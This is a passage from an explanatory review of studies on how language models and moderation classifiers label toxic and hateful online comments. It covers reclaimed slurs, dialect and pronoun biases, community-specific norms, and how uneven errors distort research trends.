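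In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one each against Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the group targeted by the slur judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. The majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts and derogatory in the rest.

The audit covered GPT-4o, three small general-purpose models, Perspective and four systems built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. It appeared in November 2026, but most of these systems are from 2024, so it does not show how the newest models would perform.

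None of the systems agreed well with the communities. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system did worse than chance on the slur against Black people. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others. WildGuard treated every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful, though its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

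Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that each post's author belonged to the community. F1 for reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were more often wrong than right. Labelling every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that with the longer prompt.

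Part of the improvement may have come from telling the models that the author was a member of the community, which the raters had always assumed but the short prompt didn't mention. The definitions themselves may have contributed little, since models repeated the prompt's wording in their explanations whichever label they chose. For example, "reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*.

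Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's written policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but calling every post reclaimed would have scored 0.74. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests it may have improved slightly, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse.

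The audit used WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 with fixed categories, so it could not add a policy to either one in this way. Even where a prompt helps, a platform usually doesn't know whether an author belongs to the community. Telling a model to assume that the author does would excuse some outsiders who use the word as an insult.

### Objections to abuse

People who object to abuse often repeat its vocabulary and sound angry, so models can mistake their comments for abuse. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) had raters and five small open models sort tweets from 2022 about women in the UK Parliament into sexist, anti-sexist and neither. The models frequently classified anti-sexist tweets as sexist, especially around politically charged events.

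When three raters disagreed on a tweet, the study unusually chose the label with the fewest votes, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with two of them. This rule can't explain the main error, which was calling anti-sexist tweets sexist. No tweet received both sexist and anti-sexist votes, so a model that made this error contradicted every rater who had judged the tweet.

Dutta and Banducci varied the style and detail of the instructions, but the models still struggled to separate the categories. Their largest model had about eight billion parameters, and current models may well do better. A prompt can target this error directly by having the model first check whether the author is quoting or criticising someone else's words, as the stepwise prompts for Brazilian political posts did.

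### Hostility without rude words

A comment such as "She should be at home with her children, not in parliament" contains no insult or swear word, but it belittles a politician because she is a woman. Stoll, Yu, Andrich and Domahidi examined how GPT-4, Llama 3 and BERT, a trained classifier from before the chatbot era, handle such comments. They used more than 24,000 German comments about female and male politicians on YouTube and X.

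According to TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025), the models detected overt insults and vulgarity well but often missed stereotyping and discrimination, particularly against women. The study counts all of these as types of incivility. Stereotyping and discrimination are forms of intolerance, so a model asked only about rude tone would be correct not to flag many of these comments.

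Studies of implicit hate speech, in which the hostility is veiled, report a similar weakness. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, attribute both false positives and misses to over-sensitivity to toxic words and mentions of vulnerable groups. An over-sensitive model will flag harmless comments that contain either, and it can pass a hostile comment that contains neither.

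Positive words may also mislead models. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a detection system that missed an insult to women in a text with positive workplace words such as "promotion", and malice about a persecuted minority in a text that contained "enjoy" and "facilities". These are individual cases, and the idea that the positive words caused the errors is the study's interpretation.

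*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that older models' confidence scores on implicit hate speech clustered at extreme values, so the scores were a poor indicator of whether a label was right. A platform that sent only low-confidence comments to human moderators would miss many of the mistakes.

Most attempted fixes give the model information that the comment leaves out. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has a language model write background information about a post to help classify it. Kim and Lee instead select labelled examples for the prompt, which makes their method few-shot. Both methods could increase false positives, as choosing similar examples did on Bluesky.

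### The same sentence about women

The German result for female politicians may arise because women receive more of the subtle comments that models miss, or because models judge the same comment differently when it is about a woman. Wang and Song's test can separate these explanations because HateCheck repeats 325 hateful sentences for all seven groups and changes only the group's name.

Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two sentences about women. So the second explanation is true of at least some current models, though the first may also be true. The problem would not be visible from an overall score, since all four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%.

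Many of the missed sentences were openly hostile, such as "I really can't stand women like you." The models' stated reasons often described these sentences as personal dislike or remarks about one individual. When the same sentence named another group, the stated reasons usually included that group's protected status. This contrast appeared in Hy4 Preview's explanations for 22 of 30 sentences it had missed for women but recognised for other groups.

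Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap for women remained. One model also began to miss more of the hateful sentences about immigrants, a group the definition doesn't mention. A definition can therefore narrow what a model flags without making the model apply the listed characteristics consistently.

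This matters a great deal for a study that compares how much hate different groups receive, but less for a study of incivility. "I really can't stand women like you" is rude whether it attacks one woman or all women, so a prompt about tone should catch it either way.

### Do models judge by surface cues?

The clearest test of this explanation changes a message's dialect but not its meaning. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. One version might read "He is late every day and he doesn't say anything" and the other "He be late every day and he don't say nothing."

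Of 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18 were more likely to call the dialect version toxic. The average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to say that the dialect version expressed anger, by 15 points on average. Twenty pairs of messages are too few to estimate the size of the effect in real discussions, but its direction was nearly always the same across models. Törnberg did not report testing whether an instruction to disregard dialect would help.

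Names had a much weaker effect. When Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies, 18 of the 19 models rated people with names common among Black Americans as more aggressive, but the average difference was about one point.

Two other studies also change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues vary the introductions and show that a cue outside the comment can affect the label, though only slightly. Wang and Song swap the group names, and their results complicate the explanation that models simply flag negative words near the name of a vulnerable group. If that were so, models would catch "I really can't stand women like you" as easily as the same sentence about Muslims, but some models seem to need stronger evidence when the group is women.

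The studies of reclaimed slurs, German politicians and anti-sexist tweets fit the explanation but don't test it, because their comments differ in many ways. For example, a model may misclassify an affectionate slur because it lacks information about the speaker, even if it can recognize that slurs are sometimes affectionate. Yue and Vance found a related pattern in real news comments, where false positives rose with each second-person word such as "you".

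Other errors occur because a model applies a different definition from the one behind the labels. A model that calls "Can you read?" toxic has probably detected an implied insult, which no single word in the comment reveals. On HateCheck, all four of Wang and Song's models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. These shared mistakes were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, where the models apply a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does.

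## Does a prompt that works in one community work in another?

A prompt that works in one community often works less well in another, because communities use words differently and have different rules about what people may say. "That was filthy" is praise after a clever move in a video game but probably an insult in a cookery forum. In a forum where experts answer science questions, moderators may delete a guess even if it is polite.

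A community's rule can fit into a prompt in one sentence, but the background needed to apply it, such as what "filthy" means to players, is much harder to supply because members rarely write it down. Results can also drop on new data from the same site. The GitHub forecasting method, for example, did worse on a second set of threads.

### The rules of 95 Reddit communities

Reddit consists of subreddits, communities whose volunteer moderators set rules and remove comments. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) ran an early test on 95 subreddits in *Watch Your Language*, using GPT-3.5, a model that is now outdated. For each subreddit, they gave the model the subreddit's description and rules and asked whether it would remove each of 1,000 comments, 500 that moderators had removed and 500 that they had kept.

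In the median subreddit, the model agreed with the moderators on 63.7% of comments, where guessing would give 50%. Its precision was 83% and its recall 39.8%, so it was usually right when it flagged a comment but missed about three in five of the comments the moderators had removed. Agreement reached 81.5% on r/movies. On r/askscience, where experts answer questions, the model caught only 11% of the removed comments.

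Kumar and colleagues report an accuracy of 38.5% for r/askscience, worse than a coin toss. This doesn't fit their precision of 87% and recall of 11%, which would give an accuracy of about 55% on a balanced set. Either there is an error in the figures, or about two-thirds of the comments tested had been removed. The low recall is still easy to explain, because judging a scientific answer takes outside knowledge and a wrong answer can be polite. For the same reason, the study is only indirect evidence on incivility.

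In a subreddit for sharing sexual images, by contrast, 68% of the model's mistakes were false positives, often because it flagged the sexual content that members had come for. Some other errors may have arisen because the removals date from 2016 and 2017, but the team appears to have used the rules in force when it ran the test.

In three subreddits, adding Reddit's site-wide etiquette to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed F1 by at most two points. Switching between two versions of GPT-3.5 released three months apart had a much larger effect, lowering median recall from 63% to 40% and raising precision from 75% to 83%.

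The team also tested the model on live comments from 62 of the subreddits in late 2023, when moderators were removing about 2% of comments. Average precision fell from 83% to 6.2%, and recall from 43% to 29%. Precision fell mostly because removed comments were rarer in the live data. Judging by the averages, the model flagged about 9% of acceptable comments in both tests, but the live data contained roughly 49 acceptable comments for every removed one.

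Moderators also overlook comments, so some of these "false" positives were probably right. Two raters reviewed the model's errors on r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of its false positives, including a comment that called another user an idiot, and on 16% of its false negatives.

Some errors came from missing context, so the team added the comment being replied to and reran the model on 4,131 comments it had misclassified. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. Because the test left out comments the model had classified correctly, it could not show whether the extra context also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

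### What written rules leave out

Official rules may add little to what a model already associates with a community's name. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared two ChatGPT prompts across 97 subreddits, one with only the subreddit's name and one with its rules as well. Adding the rules did not improve performance. The study also found that the wording of the more specific rules often doesn't show what criteria moderators apply. A rule such as "No low-effort comments" presumably means something different to each team of moderators.

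Detailed rules helped on Bluesky, where the human labellers had followed similar guidelines, but Reddit's moderators also apply habits and precedents that aren't in the rules.

Past decisions might therefore help more than rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether a version of Jev, the model that returns only a decision, could detect a violation in a subreddit and identify the broken rule. A system that never flagged anything would score 50.0. In one setup, Jev scored 53.6 with all the community's rules and 58.2 with a shorter list retrieved for each comment. Similar past decisions helped more in communities that had plenty of them, so small forums may benefit less.

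*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tested 11 prompt variants on open models. Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt's wording, as was also true with Spotify's policy.

### Guidelines for two disability communities

Studies of Reddit can't easily show whether a model's errors come from a bad rule or from applying a good rule badly. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, because its human labellers and models worked from the same guidelines. The study covers AI-generated images rather than comments, so it is only indirect evidence on incivility.

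The guidelines cover pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and pictures of people with dwarfism. For each group, they list six kinds of harmful portrayal and give background on the community. The harms include mechanical-looking eyes, blindfolds and canes held wrongly for blind people and those with low vision, and adults drawn as children or fantasy characters for people with dwarfism. Disability experts identified the harms, and two advocacy organisations helped refine the guidelines.

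Experts then labelled 1,200 images for each community. Existing safety detectors had passed all of them, but the experts judged that 32% of the images about blindness and 38% of those about dwarfism were harmful. The table shows the best F1 for each method. The second row is calculated from the share of harmful images.

| Method | Blindness and low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the true rate | 0.32 | 0.38 |
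| Flagging every image | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training image | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Guidelines only (zero-shot) | 0.35 (GPT-4o) | 0.57 (Qwen 3B) |
| Guidelines and a few examples | 0.50 (GPT-4o) | 0.54 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Guidelines turned into yes-or-no questions | 0.49 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.78 (GPT-4o) |
| Small models trained on 90 or 40 examples | 0.48 (LLaVA 7B) | 0.59 (Qwen 7B) |

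With zero-shot prompts, six of the ten general-purpose models scored close to zero, including GPT-5, which caught practically no harmful images even with the guidelines in the prompt. Examples and training help substantially compared with zero-shot prompts, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but most of the improved scores are no better than a model would get by flagging every image. Only GPT-4o's 0.78 on dwarfism is clearly higher than a model could get by simply flagging more images.

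GPT-4o reached that score by answering questions drawn from the guidelines, such as whether an adult looks like a child. If any answer differed from the expected one, the software marked the image as harmful. GPT-5 also did better with this method, which suggests that it could detect at least some of the problems but didn't classify them as harmful when prompted for an overall verdict. The stepwise prompts for Brazilian political posts split up the judgement similarly.

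Blindness may have been harder to classify because the standard was harder to apply. The experts' kappa on a shared sample was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. With 600 training examples, F1 for dwarfism rose above 0.8, while F1 for blindness barely improved.

Training also makes it harder to change the rules later. When the team removed one kind of harm from the guidelines without retraining, the trained models' F1 for the other kinds changed by an average of 16% to 23% relative to its earlier level. Adding one changed it by 18% to 29%. A community that uses yes-or-no questions can edit the list instead.

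The study also measured how often a model's stated reason matched its verdict. It used GPT-4o to list the harms mentioned in each reason. A match meant at least one harm for a verdict of "unsafe" and none for "safe". In the zero-shot setting, GPT-4o's own reasons matched its verdicts in 100% of cases for blindness and 98% for dwarfism. Qwen 3B's matched in fewer than half of cases for blindness and 83% for dwarfism.

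LLaVA 7B shows why it is worth checking whether a model's reasons match its judgements. With examples in the prompt, its F1 for blindness nearly matched GPT-4o's 0.50, but its reasons matched its judgements only 13% of the time. It may have flagged most images without finding anything wrong with them. High consistency is weaker evidence than low consistency, because a model that calls every image safe and never mentions a harm would score 100%.

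### Whose judgement counts as right?

Even with a shared definition, people inside and outside a group can disagree about which posts harm it. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 judgements of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three non-members rated how toxic each post would be to that group, so the non-members had to guess how members would feel.

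Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since raters agreed only moderately overall (alpha between 0.30 and 0.47) and two panels from the same group would also differ on some posts. But the two groups' ratings differed by more than chance would explain.

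Models did not match the members' labels well. The best model without extra training, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 69.7% of the time, while labeling every post non-toxic would have been right about 60% of the time. Training on members' labels raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 64.3% to 75.2%. The same model reached 72.3% when trained on non-members' labels and 74.9% when trained on both. Most of the gain therefore came from having human labels for this kind of post. The difference between using members' labels alone and using both sets is about two of the 669 test posts.

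Suvarna and colleagues also tested the effect of context by placing posts between an earlier comment and a reply. Context made people more likely to rate posts about Muslims, women and Black people as toxic, and less likely to rate posts about the other groups that way. Models were less accurate on posts with context. o4-mini's accuracy on these was 65.2%, which implies roughly 77% on posts without context if the test set has the same mix of the two as the full collection. The posts come from a machine-generated collection and GPT-4o wrote the surrounding comments, so accuracy on real threads could be quite different.

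In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that disagree with members of a group agree more with everyone else. They used four collections of texts labelled for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the texts with three prompts each, then compared the labels with those of individual raters.

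The models did not consistently agree more with any one demographic group. They agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. Disagreement among the raters was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. This is partly arithmetic, because when five raters split three to two, no label can match more than three of them.

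Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing some groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which compares broad categories (men and others, white and non-white, with and without a degree) across all kinds of text. A model could agree equally with both categories in each pair on average and still misjudge the few posts where group membership matters most, such as those with reclaimed slurs. Their results are therefore compatible with those of *ModelCitizens*, which selected posts about particular groups and asked members of those groups to judge them.

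### Emotes, fandom slang and remarks to teenagers

Specialised language causes problems even when everyone accepts the same definition. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), Reddit moderators reported that phrases that seem toxic can be praise among gamers, and that emotional talk about sport is wrongly flagged.

On the streaming site Twitch, viewers chat partly in emotes, small pictures with names. Some work across the site, while others belong to one streamer's channel. In *ToxiTwitch*, Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026) asked Llama 3 8B to explain both kinds. It described 93 of 100 site-wide emotes correctly but could describe only 20% of the emotes from HasanAbi, a political talk channel, and 23% of those from LolTyler1, a gaming channel.

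The team then had this small model classify 500 comments from each channel, using the same zero-shot prompt for both. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the other published figures.

| | HasanAbi | LolTyler1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to human raters | 7.8% | 23% |
| Recall | 81% | 90% |
| Precision | 30% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 46% |

Precision was slightly higher on the gaming channel, but only because more of its comments were toxic. Harmless comments there were almost three times as likely to be flagged. An older classifier had already marked all of these comments as toxic, so both rates would be lower in ordinary chat.

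Adding descriptions of the channel emotes raised precision by only one point on each channel. Software had generated the descriptions from the pictures, so the longer prompt covered what each emote looks like but still lacked the background on what viewers mean by it.

Otome games, in which players (mostly women) pursue romances with fictional men, also have their own slang. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity to label posts about these games on Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo. Perspective reached an F1 of 0.45 on Weibo and 0.30 on Reddit. The best zero-shot scores from language models were 0.69 on Weibo and 0.59 on Reddit, rising to 0.82 and 0.78 with five examples.

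The best model was DeepSeek-V3 on Weibo and GPT-4o mini on Reddit, where DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.64. Many of the remaining misses involved abbreviated swearing, insider insults or characters replaced by others that sound the same. Some false alarms were playful complaints, such as one that used a mocking nickname for a game company.

Age can matter too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, studied remarks in Chinese that people aged 13 to 21 found toxic but adults did not. One example, "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", contains no rude words. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were 49.5% to 63.5% accurate at distinguishing such remarks from harmless ones. Labelling every remark toxic would have been about 57% accurate, assuming the models faced the same mix of remarks as the study's trained classifiers.

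Telling the models the young person's age and gender and who had made the remark raised accuracy by 0.9 to 11.8 points. The speaker matters because a remark that is friendly teasing from a friend can be insulting from a stranger. But with this information, several models overstated the risk when asked how harmful each remark was. GLM-4, a Chinese model, rated 1,275 low-risk remarks too high, up from 1,170 without it. Training GLM-4 on young people's labels raised its accuracy at spotting toxic remarks from 64% to 73%, while adding examples to the prompt helped little. A platform may not know a reader's age or relationship to the speaker, or may have good reasons not to share them with a model.

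### One standard or many?

Xu's and Suvarna's teams want labels to follow the judgement of the community concerned. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) summarises the reasoning: a comment's toxicity depends on its conversation and community, so a score based on the text alone misses part of what makes it toxic. The paper also cites evidence that newcomers to political subreddits nearly match the local level of toxicity in their first comments, which suggests that people quickly learn what is normal there. The argument for following community judgement is strong in moderation, because members are the ones who will read the comments and whose jokes a bad filter will remove.

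For a researcher comparing communities, a single written definition is more useful than local standards, even if some members would reject it. The study of politicians' tweets in 26 countries used one prompt for all of them for this reason. If each forum is judged by its own standard, a strict forum and a lenient one might both have 5% of comments in violation, although the lenient forum may be far ruder. Local labels can also hide prejudice. If everyone in a forum is comfortable with contempt for immigrants, a labeller that follows their judgement will not flag it.

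The more communities differ, the more is lost by using one standard for all of them. Moderators' removals in a hundred large subreddits suggest that some norms apply across most of Reddit, some are shared by a group of subreddits and some exist in only one. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced subreddits' rules from 2011 to 2023, and its largest cluster, 634 subreddits, mostly kept to a basic rule of civility. A common standard therefore seems more realistic for rudeness than for off-topic jokes or unsourced answers, though two forums with the same civility rule may enforce it differently.

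Even when researchers use one definition of toxicity for two communities, their choices about what to count can also affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that 22.2% of general otome posts on Weibo were toxic, compared with 3.7% on Reddit, a sixfold difference. They counted insults to fictional characters as toxic because many players are attached to them. These insults made up 36% of the toxic posts on Reddit but only about 6% on Weibo. Without them, the difference would be almost ninefold.

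The same prompt can also make different errors in different communities, as it did on the two Twitch channels. Getting comparable labels therefore requires people to label some comments from each community using the same definition. It also helps to ask separately whether a comment is rude by that definition and whether the community's moderators would remove it. "That was filthy" and the friendly guess about science would then both count as civil, and only the guess would count as a violation.

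## Can a model agree with people and still give a study the wrong result?

Yes, because most studies compare groups of comments, and a model can make more errors in one group than in another. If it wrongly flags more replies than opening comments, replies will look more toxic than they are. Overall agreement with human labels won't show this, because it doesn't separate errors by group.

The problem is older than language models. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective's labels with human labels on 448,000 comments from Civil Comments. Perspective's accuracy was 92% and its F1 was 0.79, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments whose writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. A regression using Perspective's labels found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but the same regression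 with human labels found no such link.

### Toxicity and the word "you"

Yue and Vance tested language models on the common belief that toxicity in online discussions rises as people reply to one another. Most of the evidence for this belief comes from automatic labels, usually Perspective's. Yue and Vance used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, in about 271,000 reply threads. An opening comment has a depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on.

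Crowd raters labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic, and that share fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, the toxic share rose by 0.93 points per level, or almost five points over five levels.

Most of this false rise came from comments that address someone. The table shows false positive rates by the number of second-person words, such as "you", "your" and "yourself". Detoxify, a trained classifier, stood in for Perspective. The single rater is one member of the crowd, compared with the majority of the others.

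| Labeller | No second-person word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Deep replies address people more often than opening comments do. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, 23% of opening comments contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of comments six or more levels down. A labeller that too often flags comments containing "you" will therefore flag too many deep replies. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false rise disappeared.

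People who write "you" might simply be ruder, so Yue and Vance also tested comments with only the pronouns changed. Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Changing the pronouns in all 24,116 second-person comments in a 5% sample removed 67% of Haiku's false rise and 73% of Sonnet's. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

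Nobody rated the rewritten comments, and some may really be milder than the originals. As with "Can you read?", some of Haiku's false positives may also reflect a stricter standard than the crowd's. For example, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater had called toxic.

But a stricter standard doesn't explain the rise with depth. Yue and Vance imitated a stricter crowd by flagging the comments with the largest shares of toxic votes, as many as Haiku had flagged. Toxicity still fell slightly with depth, by 0.07 points per level.

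### More context and better prompts

Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level and raised Haiku's flag rate on replies from 22% to 31%. Missing context had been a plausible cause of the false rise, because both Haiku and the crowd raters had seen each comment without the one it answered.

Context had the opposite effect on people. A second group of raters, who had seen the earlier comment, judged 9,903 of the replies. They called only 1.2% of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, and their toxicity ratings also fell slightly with depth. When Haiku was given the earlier comment, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of the false rise in its toxicity ratings, so something else in these exchanges must also have contributed to the rise.

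Several prompt changes also made the trend worse. The false rise here is Haiku's trend minus the crowd's, measured in points per level on the 5% sample.

| Prompt for Haiku | Flag rate | Cohen's kappa | False rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 22.2% | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| Adds that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself | 20.4% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Adds eight labelled examples | 22.8% | 0.27 | 1.53 |
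| Adds sixteen labelled examples | 26.3% | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Lets the model reason at length first | 24.0% | 0.23 | 2.07 |

The instruction about addressing people lowered the flag rate, but it must have removed more flags near the top of threads than deep in them. The prompt with eight examples had the highest kappa, so a researcher who chose a prompt by kappa would have picked one with a larger false rise than the original prompt.

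A different question and a lower flag rate helped more. Yue and Vance had both Claude models rate comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition of toxicity, then flagged only as many comments as the crowd had. The false rise was 0.39 for Haiku and 0.49 for Sonnet. Most of Haiku's improvement came from the new question, since its false rise was already down to 0.51 with 20% of comments flagged. Most of Sonnet's came from flagging fewer comments, since its false rise was still 1.22 with 30% flagged. Of the five open models Yue and Vance also tested at the crowd's flag rate, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Granite-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had false rises of 0.18 to 0.26, and Gemma 3 27B had no clear one. All seven models over-flagged "you", but the open ones are fairly small and old, and the two Claude models were the only commercial ones tested.

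### Other forums

Yue and Vance repeated the test on four other collections from online forums. This time Haiku answered the same question as each collection's human raters, so two of the rows are about hate speech.

| Collection and question | Extra false positives on comments with "you" | Human trend per level | Haiku's trend per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments, toxicity | 16.9 points | −0.12 | +0.93 |
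| Reddit, abuse | 5.4 points | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| Reddit, hate speech | 2.9 points | −2.52 | −1.19 |
| Gab, hate speech | 5.9 points | −1.95 | −1.01 |
| Wikipedia talk pages, personal attacks | 7.8 points | +3.74 | +3.06 |

Haiku over-flagged comments containing "you" everywhere except in a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, where a second-person word did not make a false positive more likely. On these forums, its trends pointed the right way but were too weak. The bias was smaller there, and most of the human trends were much steeper.

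Changing the question also affected the result. When Haiku judged the Gab posts for toxicity instead of hate speech, its trend rose slightly, by 0.24 points per level. A researcher who compared that result with the older hate speech labels could mistake a change of concept for a change in behaviour.

### Why uneven errors create a trend

A trend is a weighted sum of labels:

L(v) = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if a labeller calls comment i toxic and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ add up to zero because a trend compares comments with one another. For a trend with depth, comments deeper than average have positive weights and shallower ones have negative weights.

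Let zᵢ be the human label and yᵢ the model's. T is the model's true positive rate (another name for recall) and F is its false positive rate. For a toxic comment, yᵢ can be written as T + (yᵢ − T), and for a non-toxic one as F + (yᵢ − F). The weights of the toxic comments add up to L(z), the human trend. Since all the weights together add up to zero, those of the non-toxic comments add up to −L(z). The model's trend is therefore

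L(y) = (T − F) × L(z) + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − F) over non-toxic comments + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − T) over toxic comments

The first term is the human trend on a smaller scale. If T is 70% and F is 15%, a real rise of 10 points appears as 5.5 points. The second term is zero on average if false positives are equally likely everywhere, and positive if they are more common deep in threads. The third term depends in the same way on the share of toxic comments that the model catches. As long as T is larger than F, only the last two terms can create a trend where none exists or reverse a real one.

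For Haiku, T was 65.1% and F was 18.8%, so the first term is 0.463 × −0.12, or about −0.06. The uneven false positives add 0.94 and the uneven true positives add 0.04. Apart from rounding, the three terms sum to the reported rise of 0.93.

In a hypothetical study of 100 opening comments and 100 replies, people label ten in each group as toxic, and the model catches 70% of the toxic ones in each. Its false positive rate is 10% on opening comments and 20% on replies.

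| | Opening comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to people | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments the model flags | 7 | 7 |
| Non-toxic comments the model flags | 9 | 18 |
| Total flags | 16 | 25 |

The model's labels show a rise from 16% to 25% where people's labels show no change. Comparing the two shares gives each reply a weight of 1/100 and each opening comment a weight of −1/100, which makes the first and third terms zero. The overall false positive rate is 27 out of 180, or 15%, so an even spread would put 13.5 false positives in each group. With 18 among the replies and 9 among the opening comments, the second term is (18 − 13.5)/100 − (9 − 13.5)/100 = 0.09, which is the whole nine-point rise.

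### Why a high kappa doesn't settle it

Haiku did not agree with the crowd very well to begin with. Of every 1,000 news comments, the crowd labelled 76 toxic. Haiku flagged 65.1% of these, about 49, but it also flagged 18.8% of the other 924, about 174. The crowd therefore agreed with only about 22% of its flags. Haiku's kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater. A researcher who had checked either the share of matching flags or the kappa would have had reason to distrust the labels.

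Even a higher kappa would not have proved the trend right. In the small example, kappa is 0.38, and it would be the same if 13 of the 27 false positives were on opening comments and 14 on replies, but the false rise would shrink from nine points to one.

Yue and Vance calculated how much a labeller's errors could distort the trend in the news comments. A labeller that had a kappa of 0.9 and flagged comments at the same rate as the crowd could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. These limits are worst cases, in which every error falls on the comments that affect the trend most. In practice, labellers with higher kappas usually distorted trends less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or produced a significant one where the human labels had none. On the news comments, the classifiers that reached a kappa of 0.6 had learned partly from the same raters'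 labels.

Kappa was a poor guide to choosing among the language models. When all seven flagged at the same rate as the crowd, Sonnet had the highest kappa (0.33) but also the largest false rise, while Gemma had a lower kappa (0.26) and no clear false rise.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, isolated the same problem in a simulation about a drug's side effects, where the true effect was 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy gave estimates that were further from the truth. One missed more side effects among patients who took the drug and gave 0.37, while the other missed more among those who didn't and gave 1.43.

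Collecting more comments doesn't help either. Yue and Vance drew samples of different sizes and tested whether toxicity rose significantly with depth, fell significantly or did neither. Haiku's labels gave a different result from the crowd's in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in all samples of 100,000. A larger sample reduces random error, so it makes a false trend look more certain.

The same errors can affect comparisons between communities. In 74 pairs of news sites, the crowd's labels showed a clear difference in the share of toxic comments. Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

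Such mistakes are also common outside toxicity research. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to relabel data from 21 social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the new labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about statistical significance in about 31% of cases. Missed effects were more common than false ones, and results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. These models are now old, but uneven errors can also mislead studies that use newer ones.

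### Correcting the estimate with human labels

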